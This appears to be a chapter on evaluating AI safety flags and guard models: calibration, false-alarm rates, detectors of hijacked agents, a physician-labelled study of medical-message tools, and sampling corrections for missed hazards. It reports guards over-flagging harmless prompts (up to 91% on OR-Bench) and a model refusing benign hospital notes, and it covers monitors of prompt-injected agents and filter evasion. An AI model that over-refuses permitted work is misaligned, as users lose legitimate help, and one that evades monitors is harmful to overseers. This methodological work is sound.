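Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the first broad study of guard calibration, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, two years before Hu's. They tested nine guards on twelve data sets and found them overconfident. Several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Even the lowest average ECE was 0.144 for prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for responses (MD-Judge).

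Some of the highest ECE values come from test sets that contain only one true class. When every example is a hazard, a confident guard's ECE is close to its miss rate. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.09 on OpenAI's moderation data, which mixes safe and unsafe text, and 0.68 on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench.

Liu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, with much less success than Hu. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other data sets. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on XSTest, but its average ECE over seven prompt sets fell only from 0.285 to 0.263. On OpenAI's data, its ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.120. MD-Judge's calibration became worse on average.

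The two studies tested different models, which may explain some of the contrast. But Hu's fitting and testing halves came from the same seven sources in the same proportions, while Liu and colleagues fitted on one source and tested on others, as an operator must. Hu's result is best read as an upper limit on what a temperature can achieve in use. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found a similar difficulty with a more elaborate method, in which a second model estimates the probability that a guard's verdict is right. On 13 data sets not used in training, the best combination still had an average ECE of 0.206.

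Calibration also depends on the chatbot being monitored. Liu and colleagues grouped responses by the model that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on responses from Qwen and 0.373 on those from Koala, an older chatbot, though some of the groups were small.

Lek and colleagues tried to improve calibration by changing how a guard computes its score. Their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Compared with twelve existing guards on seven data sets, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 0.088 against 0.109 for WildGuard.

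One of those seven sets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, so the ECE there is again measured within one class. Without PHTest, the average is 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.088 for WildGuard, which halves LLaDA-Guard's lead. Lek and colleagues also assume that hazards and benign items are equally common when they turn the score into a probability, so an operator would still have to correct that probability for the prevalence of hazards in real traffic.

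Writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict can make a guard's score useless. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, leaving no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard trained to give only the label had usable scores, and rescaling them with a single temperature reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.043 to 0.015.

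### Harmless text that looks dangerous

Newer guards still differ widely in how often they flag harmless text that contains alarming words. Lek and colleagues tested guards on the harmless prompts in PHTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. The false-alarm rates were 5% for Llama Guard 3, 12% for LLaDA-Guard, 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard, 23% for WildGuard and 72% for a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian.

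*Exstill* (2026) reports a harder test, run by the developers of two of the guards in it. The test used the thousand most difficult prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that seem toxic but are not. The developers' own guards flagged 7% and 15% of the prompts, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 11%. Two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 73% and 82%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 91%. On a broader set of harmless content, the last three guards flagged 18% to 29%. These guards were the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of benign items.

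Many guard comparisons combine the two kinds of error in an average F1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* averages the F1 from three data sets with equal weight. About 44% of the prompts in XSTest are unsafe, but only about 7% of those in ToxicChat, which come from users of a public chatbot demonstration. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the flag from the running example would have an F1 of 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second. This gap comes entirely from the different shares of unsafe prompts, though a reader could easily take it as a sign that ToxicChat is harder. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity, which are more useful here.

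### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of changing either the benign items or the whole benchmark. Their main training set, AgentDrift, consists of 12,536 synthetic sessions, some hijacked, in which an AI agent uses tools such as email or banking. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 is based on which tools the agent called and simple features such as the number of calls.

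At the threshold chosen in training, the flag fired on 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its PPV at a 2% attack rate therefore ranged from 3.9% if all benign sessions were hard negatives to 11.7% if none were. In the test set, 27% of benign sessions were hard negatives, but nobody knows the percentage for a real company's agents.

A second detector, which counts words, looked almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999, because it had learned to tell apart the templates used to generate the sessions. AgentDrift used a different template for each category, and the token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones.

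Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors trained on AgentDrift against AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real agents. All of them ranked sessions about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on other tasks within AgentDojo, the AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.996, so the sessions contained usable signals. But these signals included another artefact, because five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones.

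One system, AlignmentCheck, did well on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93. This monitor, released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either benchmark. Its alerts were less dependable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it flagged 3.8% of the benign runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% of the benign sessions in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV would be 32% on AgentDojo (interval 20% to 59%) and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

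### Case mix

New medical tests have also looked excellent in early studies and then disappointed doctors. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to find out why. One of the two main problems they identified was that studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the range of people tested, which researchers now call the *spectrum effect*, or the effect of case mix.

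*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's error rates can differ between groups of people. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the dividing line. Its error rates therefore depend on the share of people tested who are near that line. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into a pregnancy or not pregnant, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks.

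They give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a case-control study that takes patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a doctor's patients with a cough or cold have a bacterial infection, the case-control rates give a PPV of 78% and the general-population rates give 50%. Adjusting for prevalence is therefore not enough when sensitivity and specificity were measured on the wrong mix of people.

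Assembled safety benchmarks can produce this effect in several ways. ToxiGen's annotators rated each statement's toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu excluded those rated 3, so the statements nearest the dividing line are missing. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that medical case-control studies often have this flaw, because they recruit people whose status is clearer than that of patients seen in practice. XSTest and OR-Bench do the opposite by including benign items that their creators chose because they look dangerous.

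The constructed example below shows the two influences together. The flag fires at the same rate on each kind of item in the test set and in real traffic, and only the mix of items differs.

| Kind of item | Flagged | Share in the test set | Share in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant hazard | 95% | 80% of hazards | 40% of hazards |
| Subtle hazard | 50% | 20% of hazards | 60% of hazards |
| Ordinary benign item | 1% | 50% of benign items | 98% of benign items |
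| Alarming benign item | 30% | 50% of benign items | 2% of benign items |

The test set overstates the flag's sensitivity, giving 86% when the figure in traffic is 68%. It overstates the false-alarm rate much more, giving 15.5% when the figure in traffic is 1.6%. An evaluator who combined the test rates with the correct prevalence of 1% would predict a PPV of 5.3%, but the true figure is 30%. A test set with a different mix of examples could reverse either error, so no standard correction works for benchmark results.

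In real systems, error rates can vary widely with the kind of prompt. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity. One monitor, whose threshold was set using benign prompts with alarming content, flagged 59% of benign prompts written in the style of an attack. The language model itself refused between 5% and 65% of harmful prompts, depending on how they were phrased. Deliberate attempts to evade a filter lower its sensitivity further, and *TRACE* found that guard models differ in how well they withstand such attempts.

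Abbasi and colleagues changed only the benign sessions, so case mix explains the threefold range in PPV that they found. It does not fully explain why some detectors fell to chance. AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful hijacking, and Abbasi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiment which difference was responsible. The templates were part of the problem. They are a risk whenever hazards and benign items come from separate sources, because a detector can then succeed by recognising the source.

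### Comparing flags and predicting alerts

Assembled tests are good for comparing flags, because every flag can judge the same items and much of the chance variation cancels. Which flag does better can still depend on the mix of items. Suppose a rival to the flag in the constructed example catches 90% of blatant hazards and 65% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 85% on the test set, where the original's is 86%, and 75% in traffic, where the original's is 68%. Separate results for each kind of item would show this, and a flag that is better on every kind is better in any mix. Hu's results by benchmark are therefore more useful to an operator than the overall ranking.

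Researchers can also build pairs of items that differ in one respect, which real traffic rarely provides. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard asked to judge only the response should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Only the prompt had changed, so it must have caused the extra false alarms. Liu and colleagues had seen the same tendency in three versions of Llama Guard, which were much more likely to call an empty response unsafe if the prompt was unsafe. A developer can act on such a finding without knowing how often unsafe prompts receive safe responses, for instance by using separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. The two guards that do this, ShieldGemma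 and NemoGuard, hardly changed their verdicts.

Tests on assembled examples are a poor guide to how many alerts a flag will raise in use. If WildGuard's false-alarm rate of 13.1% on *Safety-Flag* applied to a service with a million benign outputs a day, reviewers would face 131,000 false alarms a day. The real number is probably much lower, since few ordinary outputs resemble the benign items in XSTest, but the benchmark results aren't enough to work out how much lower. Even a flag that raised no false alarms on 700 benign items could have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.43%. At that rate, with 90% sensitivity and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, its PPV would be about 2%.

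An operator can measure the alert volume without labels by running the flag on a day's traffic and counting the alerts. Reviewers can then estimate the PPV by reading a random sample of those alerts. Sensitivity in use is harder to measure because someone has to find the missed hazards scattered among the unflagged outputs.

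## What a fully adjudicated study of real messages shows

In their study of Medicaid text messages, Basu and colleagues looked for missed hazards by having physicians label every message, whether or not a tool had flagged it. This was feasible because hazards were fairly common, at 165 in 2,000 messages, a prevalence of 8.25%.

### How the study worked

The messages came from 1,679 patients of a care network in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, who sent them between January 2023 and November 2025. The sample leaves out purely administrative messages, so hazards are presumably rarer in the whole inbox. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing the tools' outputs or, at first, each other's labels (agreement: kappa 0.82).

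The researchers used another 1,280 messages for development, 570 for training and 710 for choosing thresholds and calibrating scores. They then froze the settings and ran the tools on the test messages. The large language models were not trained on the network's messages. The researchers prompted them to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt.

Basu and colleagues decided in advance that a tool working without a clinician had to reach at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They based these targets on the trial of IDx-DR, an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The comparison is lenient on the message tools. At 80% sensitivity, a tool would still miss 16.5 hazards in every 1,000 messages, and some hazards, such as a child's overdose, are too urgent to be caught at a later appointment, as a slowly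 worsening retina often can be.

The other target was for tools whose flags a clinician would read. It required a sensitivity of at least 80%, with stricter versions up to 95%, and set no minimum specificity. A rule that flags every message meets every version, so a tool can meet the target without being useful.

### What the tools caught

The next table gives the results for seven of the thirteen configurations. The last column shows how many hazards each configuration would catch, on average, if it flagged the same number of messages at random. Flagging 15% of messages at random, for example, catches about 15% of the hazards.

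| Tool | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hits by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 160 | 5 | 1,665 | 170 | 97.0% | 9.3% | 151 |
| Controller, low threshold | 154 | 11 | 1,674 | 161 | 93.3% | 8.8% | 151 |
| Action recommender | 70 | 95 | 363 | 1,472 | 42.4% | 80.2% | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 112 | 252 | 1,583 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 25 |
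| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 116 | 237 | 1,598 | 29.7% | 87.1% | 24 |
| Controller, high threshold | 4 | 161 | 6 | 1,829 | 2.4% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 162 | 10 | 1,825 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 1 |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here uses the words in a message, has the highest sensitivity. It finds 160 hazards, but it flags 91% of all messages, and flagging the same share at random would find about 151. GPT-5.5 and Claude catch fewer than a third of the hazards, but that is about twice as many as they would catch by flagging the same number of messages at random. None of the three is good enough for a clinic. Choosing by sensitivity alone would favor logistic regression, even though it barely separates hazardous messages from the rest.

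The controller's two rows come from the same scores, which have an AUROC of 0.561. At the low threshold, the controller does no better than flagging messages at random, within sampling error.

Among the configurations that gave scores, AUROCs ranged from 0.50, for hand-written keyword rules, to 0.61. The language models and the action recommender, which chooses one of eight responses from self-care to emergency services, gave no scores, so their AUROCs are unknown, but they can be compared with the others at a similar false-alarm rate. At a specificity of at least 80%, the best tool with a score caught 54 hazards and the action recommender caught 70. GPT-5.5 caught 53, with about a third fewer false alarms than the best tool with a score. The tools without scores were therefore probably somewhat better at telling hazards from benign messages, but still poor.

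No tool reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity at any threshold, and neither did any of the 217 voting rules the researchers tried. The most balanced rule flagged a message if at least three of the thirteen tools did, and it reached 68.5% sensitivity and 57.5% specificity.

Errors in the physicians' labels are unlikely to explain results this low. If the physicians had caught 90% of hazards and wrongly marked 1% of benign messages, a perfect flag would still have shown a sensitivity of about 89%. However, a kappa of 0.82 at this prevalence implies that the physicians split on roughly 70 to 80 messages. According to the article, all three physicians judged each of the 1,835 benign messages benign. If that is literally true, all the splits were among the 165 hazards, and more than 40% of the hazards had a dissenting vote. Reporting sensitivity separately for unanimous and contested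 hazards would show how much of the failure came from messages that physicians found unclear.

### The screens that met the lower target

Basu and colleagues are more hopeful about two ways of using the tools with clinicians. One is logistic regression at a higher threshold, which catches 141 of the 165 hazards (85.5%) and flags 729 of every 1,000 messages. A lottery that flagged 729 in 1,000 would catch 72.9% of the hazards, or about 120. The advantage over a lottery follows from the definition of the share flagged:

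sensitivity − share flagged = (1 − *p*) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this screen, that is 0.9175 × (0.855 + 0.282 − 1), or about 12.6 percentage points, which amounts to 21 extra hazards in 2,000 messages. The advantage is nearly four times the standard deviation of the lottery's result, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Compared with having clinicians read every message, the screen saves them from reading 542 messages but misses the 24 hazards among them. The other 518 are benign, so the screen is worth using only if missing a hazard is less than about 22 times as bad as reading a benign message. Basu and colleagues trained their controller to treat a miss as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. By that ratio, reading every message is better than using the screen.

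Logistic regression at its original threshold does slightly better by the same test, because it spares clinicians 34 benign messages for each missed hazard (170 messages for five misses). Two more misses would have reversed this result, and a difference of two is well within sampling error.

The 85.5% is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose this screen using the test messages themselves. They tried every threshold of every tool with a score, along with the combinations, and kept the one with the highest specificity at a sensitivity of 85% or more. They state in their limitations section that they chose no threshold on the test set, which is true of the results in the table above but not of this screen. A hospital would have to choose the threshold on other messages and might end up at a rather different operating point.

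Under the other proposal, a clinician reads any message flagged by at least two of the thirteen tools. This catches 155 hazards (93.9%) but sends 88% of messages to the clinician. Choosing the same share of messages at random would catch about 145.

| Tools that flagged the message | Messages | Hazards | Share that are hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 244 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2 or 3 | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
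| 4 to 6 | 386 | 49 | 12.7% |
| 7 or more | 120 | 30 | 25.0% |

The share of hazards rises steadily with the number of flags. Treating these four groups as a score gives an AUROC of about 0.64, higher than any single tool's. A clinic could use this score to order its queue and still read every message. Clinicians who started with the messages that had at least four flags would find 79 of the 165 hazards, or 48%, in the first quarter of their reading. The proposal to take no action on the first group is harder to defend, since about one in 24 of its messages is a hazard.

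### Scripted and real messages

The researchers also gave the tools 41 cases written by physicians, 27 of them hazards. The language models caught far more of these hazards. The study's F1 scores let readers calculate how many of the 14 benign cases each model flagged.

| Model | Scripted hazards caught | Scripted benign cases flagged | Real hazards caught | Real benign messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
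| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 27 (85%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 30% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2% | 0.5% |

The fall in sensitivity overstates how much worse the models were at distinguishing the two kinds of message, because they flagged a smaller share of both. The average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.69 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.71 to 0.59 for GPT-5.5. The first figure in each pair is very uncertain because there were only 14 benign scripted cases.

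A clinic that knew only Claude's error rates on scripted messages and the true prevalence would have predicted a PPV of about 15%, close to the actual 17%. It would also have expected Claude to miss about 31 of the 165 hazards, but Claude missed 116.

The researchers also tested a proposed improvement, which gave each model the eight most similar labelled messages from the development set as examples. With these examples, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught all 27 hazards in the scripted cases, and Gemini caught 20. On the real messages, the number of hazards caught fell from 49 to 36 for Claude and from 53 to 43 for GPT-5.5, and rose from three to four for Gemini. A developer who tested only on the scripted cases would have adopted a change that made two of the three models miss more real hazards.

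The real messages used simpler language, and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted cases. Wording can matter. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice, reports that even strong models change their recommendations when clinically irrelevant features of a patient's text change. But the scripted hazards were also meant to be typical, so they may have been more obvious. Rewriting the real messages in plain medical English would have separated the effect of wording from the effect of obviousness, but nobody did this.

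*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found no such drop, on much less data. It tested a small language model, Steerling-8B, on 200 cases written by physicians and 200 real Medicaid cases. The model caught 47 of the 132 hazards in the written cases (36%), and the paper's totals imply that it caught four of the 12 in the real cases (33%). With only 12 hazards, the true figure for real cases could be from about 14% to 61%. The pooled sensitivity of 35% comes almost entirely from the written cases, which contained 132 of the 144 hazards.

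### Subgroups

A flag that works for most patients can still fail a particular group. Basu and colleagues planned to compare sensitivity by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to add a warning for any group with fewer than 30 hazards. The main article does not report sensitivity for each group, but the patient numbers show how much the comparison could reveal. The next table assumes that hazards were spread evenly among patients.

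| Group | Patients | Expected hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 1,109 | 109 |
| Men and boys | 570 | 56 |
| African American | 702 | 69 |
| White | 697 | 68 |
| Hispanic | 62 | 6 |
| Asian | 30 | 3 |

If a tool caught 22 of 69 hazards in one group, its sensitivity there would be 32%, with an interval from 22% to 44%. The study could therefore detect only a large difference between African American and white patients, of around 20 percentage points. If the tool caught two of six hazards among Hispanic patients, the interval would run from about 10% to 70%, so finding no difference for that group would be almost no evidence that the tool works equally well for them.

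The article gives one range for the sensitivity of logistic regression, from 75.8% if the tool had caught none of the hazards from patients whose group is unrecorded to 97.6% if it had caught all of them. This calculation is strange because the researchers have the tool's results for those patients' messages and know that its overall sensitivity is 97.0%. They are missing only the patients' groups.

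### Judging the study by medical standards

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should contain. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the list to AI with 18 new or modified items. Both lists cover what researchers disclose, but a thoroughly reported study can still be badly designed, as Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026) note in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*. QUADAS-2, a tool from 2011, assesses whether a study's design could have distorted its results.

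QUADAS-2 judges a study in four domains: how the researchers selected patients, how they ran the test, how they established the truth, and whether every patient received both the test and the reference standard and was included in the analysis. Its successor, QUADAS-3 (2026), judges each estimate instead of the whole study. This suits Basu and colleagues' article because two of the sensitivities it reports deserve different judgements.

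| QUADAS-2 domain | GPT-5.5's 32.1% | The screen's 85.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Unclear | Unclear |
| Test under evaluation | Low risk of bias | High risk: threshold chosen on the test messages |
| Reference standard | Low risk: blinded physicians | Low risk: blinded physicians |
| Flow and timing | Low risk: all 2,000 messages labelled | Low risk: all 2,000 messages labelled |

Patient selection is unclear because the main article does not specify whether the 2,000 messages were a random sample of the eligible ones. The STARD checklist for medical tests includes whether participants formed a "consecutive, random, or convenience series". This may be the most important item for a safety flag. If the researchers had favoured messages that looked worrying, the prevalence would be too high and the benign messages would be unusually hard to classify.

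Under the STARD-AI checklist, a study should also report the characteristics of the training, validation and test sets. The article describes the test patients in detail but does not report how many hazards the development messages contained. This omission matters because Basu and colleagues attribute the tools' poor calibration to a difference between the validation messages and the real ones. They also suggest that the retrieved examples suited scripted cases better than real messages. Both explanations are puzzling if the development and test messages came from the same service over the same period, as the article says.

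STARD's item on missing and indeterminate results is easy to overlook when software normally returns an answer. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a language model could not process three of 1,020 hospital notes because their content triggered its safety filters for violence or self-harm. Three notes hardly matter in that study, but in a test of a flag for suicide risk, the refused items could be mostly hazards, and leaving them out would distort the sensitivity.

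Kachmar and colleagues recommend that studies of language models used without further training report the exact model, the access date, the prompt, the settings, repeat runs and the rule that turns an answer into a decision. Basu and colleagues name the models and the main setting, but apart from the version with added examples, they tried only one safety prompt per model. They did not test an ordinary prompt for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the instruction to err towards escalation had any effect. Even with that instruction, Gemini flagged only 13 messages in 2,000. All three companies have since released newer models, whose error rates on these messages could be quite different.

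STARD-AI adds an item on commercial interests. Several authors are affiliated with Waymark, the network's operator, and the physicians who labelled the messages were salaried staff of the network. One of the tested systems was also the network's own. This could have biased the study in that system's favour, but the published results reflect poorly on it. The connection is more relevant to the optimistic interpretation of the two screens.

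The study also covers a single network, whose patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally. Each tool received one message on its own and could not ask a follow-up question, whereas a nurse would probably ask one if the message were ambiguous. The researchers did not measure how well the network's staff find hazards without the tools, so a sensitivity of 32% or 85% does not show whether the tools would make patients safer.

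### Other studies of real records and messages

Language models can do much better on real medical text when the question is factual. In the study of hospital notes, a model judged whether a patient had recently lived in a long-term care facility, and human reviewers supplied the reference labels. At one hospital system, where 7.5% of 1,017 patients' notes met the definition, the model had 97% sensitivity, 98% specificity and a PPV of 78%. GPT-5.5's PPV on the Medicaid messages was 17% at almost the same prevalence. At a second hospital system, with a prevalence of 4.5%, the PPV was 40%. With a revised prompt, the PPV rose to 52% but the model missed one more case, which suggests that results from a single prompt may understate what a model can do.

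Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, used a small OpenAI model to look for infections after surgery. It found all of them, with a specificity of 69.4%, and reduced the number of records staff had to screen by 66%. A random third of the records would have contained only about a third of the infections, so the model was useful despite its many false alarms. However, an infection usually leaves several traces in a hospital record, while a text message may contain only a vague complaint.

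Neither study involves a safety hazard in a conversation, so both are only distant comparisons. Other recent work is closer in subject but does not label every item independently. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes an emergency flag for messages from pregnant women and new mothers. Nurses see its results and override the wrong ones, which gives a running count of false alarms and missed emergencies with little extra work. However, a nurse who has seen the flag may be inclined to agree with it.

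In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied the system's red alerts and rated 92% of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Because the panel reviewed only outputs that came with an alert, this is evidence about the quality of that advice, but not about how many dangerous decisions passed without an alert.

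## Estimating misses when most traffic is never reviewed

The physicians read all the Medicaid messages, but few operators can have people read all their live traffic. Reviewers usually read only what the flag marks.

Suppose the flag marks 585 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers read only those. They confirm 90 hazards, so the PPV is 15.4%. They don't know the sensitivity, because the ten missed hazards are among the 9,415 outputs that nobody has read. If the flag had missed 200 hazards instead of ten, the reviewers would have seen the same 585 outputs. An evaluator who used only the reviewed outputs would calculate a sensitivity of 90/90, or 100%, and a specificity of zero, since every benign output in the review had set off the flag.

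This error is called *verification bias*. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that it always affects sensitivity and specificity, but that the predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked. Verification bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals, 54% of which had it.

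### Sampling the unflagged outputs

The remedy is to also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Suppose reviewers read a fifth of them, 1,883 outputs, and find two hazards. Each sampled output represents five unflagged outputs, so the evaluator multiplies the counts in the unflagged row by five.

| | Hazards found | Benign outputs found | Estimated hazards | Estimated benign outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
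| Flagged (all 585 read) | 90 | 495 | 90 | 495 |
| Unflagged (1,883 of 9,415 read) | 2 | 1,881 | 10 | 9,405 |

The raw counts would give a sensitivity of 90/92, or 98%, and a specificity of 79%. The scaled counts give the correct 90% and 95%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. With *F* for the number of flagged outputs, *U* for the number of unflagged ones and *m* for the share of hazards in the unflagged sample, it is

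sensitivity = *F* × PPV / (*F* × PPV + *U* × *m*)

The correction can reverse a conclusion. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 75 of 100 patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with a normal scan do. The biopsies find disease in 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 40. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity 58%, but the corrected figures are 57% and 91%.

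Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that the correction is unstable when reviewers find few misses. The flag's reviewers found two hazards in their sample. If they had found none, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. With one it would be 95%, and with three 86%. Finding two is compatible with a total of 2 to 33 misses, so the sensitivity could be between 73% and 98%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had their diagnosis checked. The true AUROC was 0.75, but five repetitions gave corrected values from 0.55 to 0.85.

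Reviewer mistakes matter more among unflagged outputs than among flagged ones. A reviewer who wrongly marks one benign output in a thousand as a hazard would roughly double the estimated number of misses.

#### When the sample is not random

The correction assumes that the reviewed outputs are a random sample of the unflagged ones. Operators often review an unflagged output because a user complained about it, and such outputs are probably far more likely to be hazardous than the rest. Extrapolating from them would overestimate the number of misses. If the operator has recorded what prompted each review, the evaluator can group the outputs accordingly and correct each group separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for patients whose referral depended on three screening tests. But de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test from the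 same data whether unrecorded factors also affected referral.

User reports can't replace a random sample either. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violations and the number of confirmed user reports.

Another shortcut is to have people check the flagged outputs and a language model check the unflagged ones. de Groot and colleagues call the resulting error *differential verification bias*, because the two halves of the table define a hazard differently. Their example is a test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result had only a telephone follow-up. When de Groot and colleagues recalculated the results from X-rays alone, the NPV fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

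#### When reviewers find nothing

The flag may have missed hazards even if a random sample of outputs contains none. If the true hazard rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random outputs contain no hazards is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. This gives the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a sample of *n* outputs contains no hazards, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

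If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged outputs and find no hazards, the hazard rate among unflagged outputs could still be 0.3%. At that rate, the flag would have missed 28 hazards among the 9,415 unflagged outputs, and its sensitivity would be only 76%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 outputs without finding a hazard. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, since this calculation assumes that they would have recognised any hazard they read.

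### Reading more outputs near the threshold

If the flag produces a score, many of the missed hazards will probably score just below the threshold. Reviewers can find them faster by dividing the unflagged outputs into score ranges, called *strata*, and reading a larger share of the outputs in the higher ranges. The evaluator then weights the results from each stratum by its true size.

Suppose the flag has processed a million outputs at 1% prevalence. It leaves 941,500 unflagged, including 1,000 hazards. Of those hazards, 800 are among the 41,500 outputs just below the threshold, and 200 are among the other 900,000. Reviewers have time to check 5,000 of the unflagged outputs.

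| Plan | Read near the threshold | Read from the rest | 95% margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 220 | about 4,780 | ±7.7 points |
| Stratified sample | 1,500 | 3,500 | ±4.8 points |

In the stratified sample, each hazard found near the threshold represents about 28 hazards, and each one found in the low-scoring group represents 257, about nine times as many. If reviewers find 29 hazards near the threshold and one in the low-scoring group, the estimate is 802 + 257 = 1,059 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 89.5%. If they find none in the low-scoring group, the sensitivity is 91.8%, and if they find two, it is 87.2%.

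The best number of outputs to read from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is its share of hazards. This rule is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Here, it assigns 30% of the reading to 4% of the outputs. Most of the reading still goes to the low-scoring group because it is so large. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that the rule requires the standard deviations, which nobody knows before reading any outputs.

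Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, avoid this problem by labelling a small pilot sample in each group and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between groups. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments already labelled for toxicity, and it caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

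To estimate the misses, the study used a small language model to sort the remaining comments into groups. The best version needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample. For personal attacks on six Reddit forums, the method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. A poor sorting model reduces this advantage but doesn't bias the estimate, because people label every sampled comment and weighting corrects for the unequal sampling.

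At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues select each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then divide by that probability when calculating the result. For three policies, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%.

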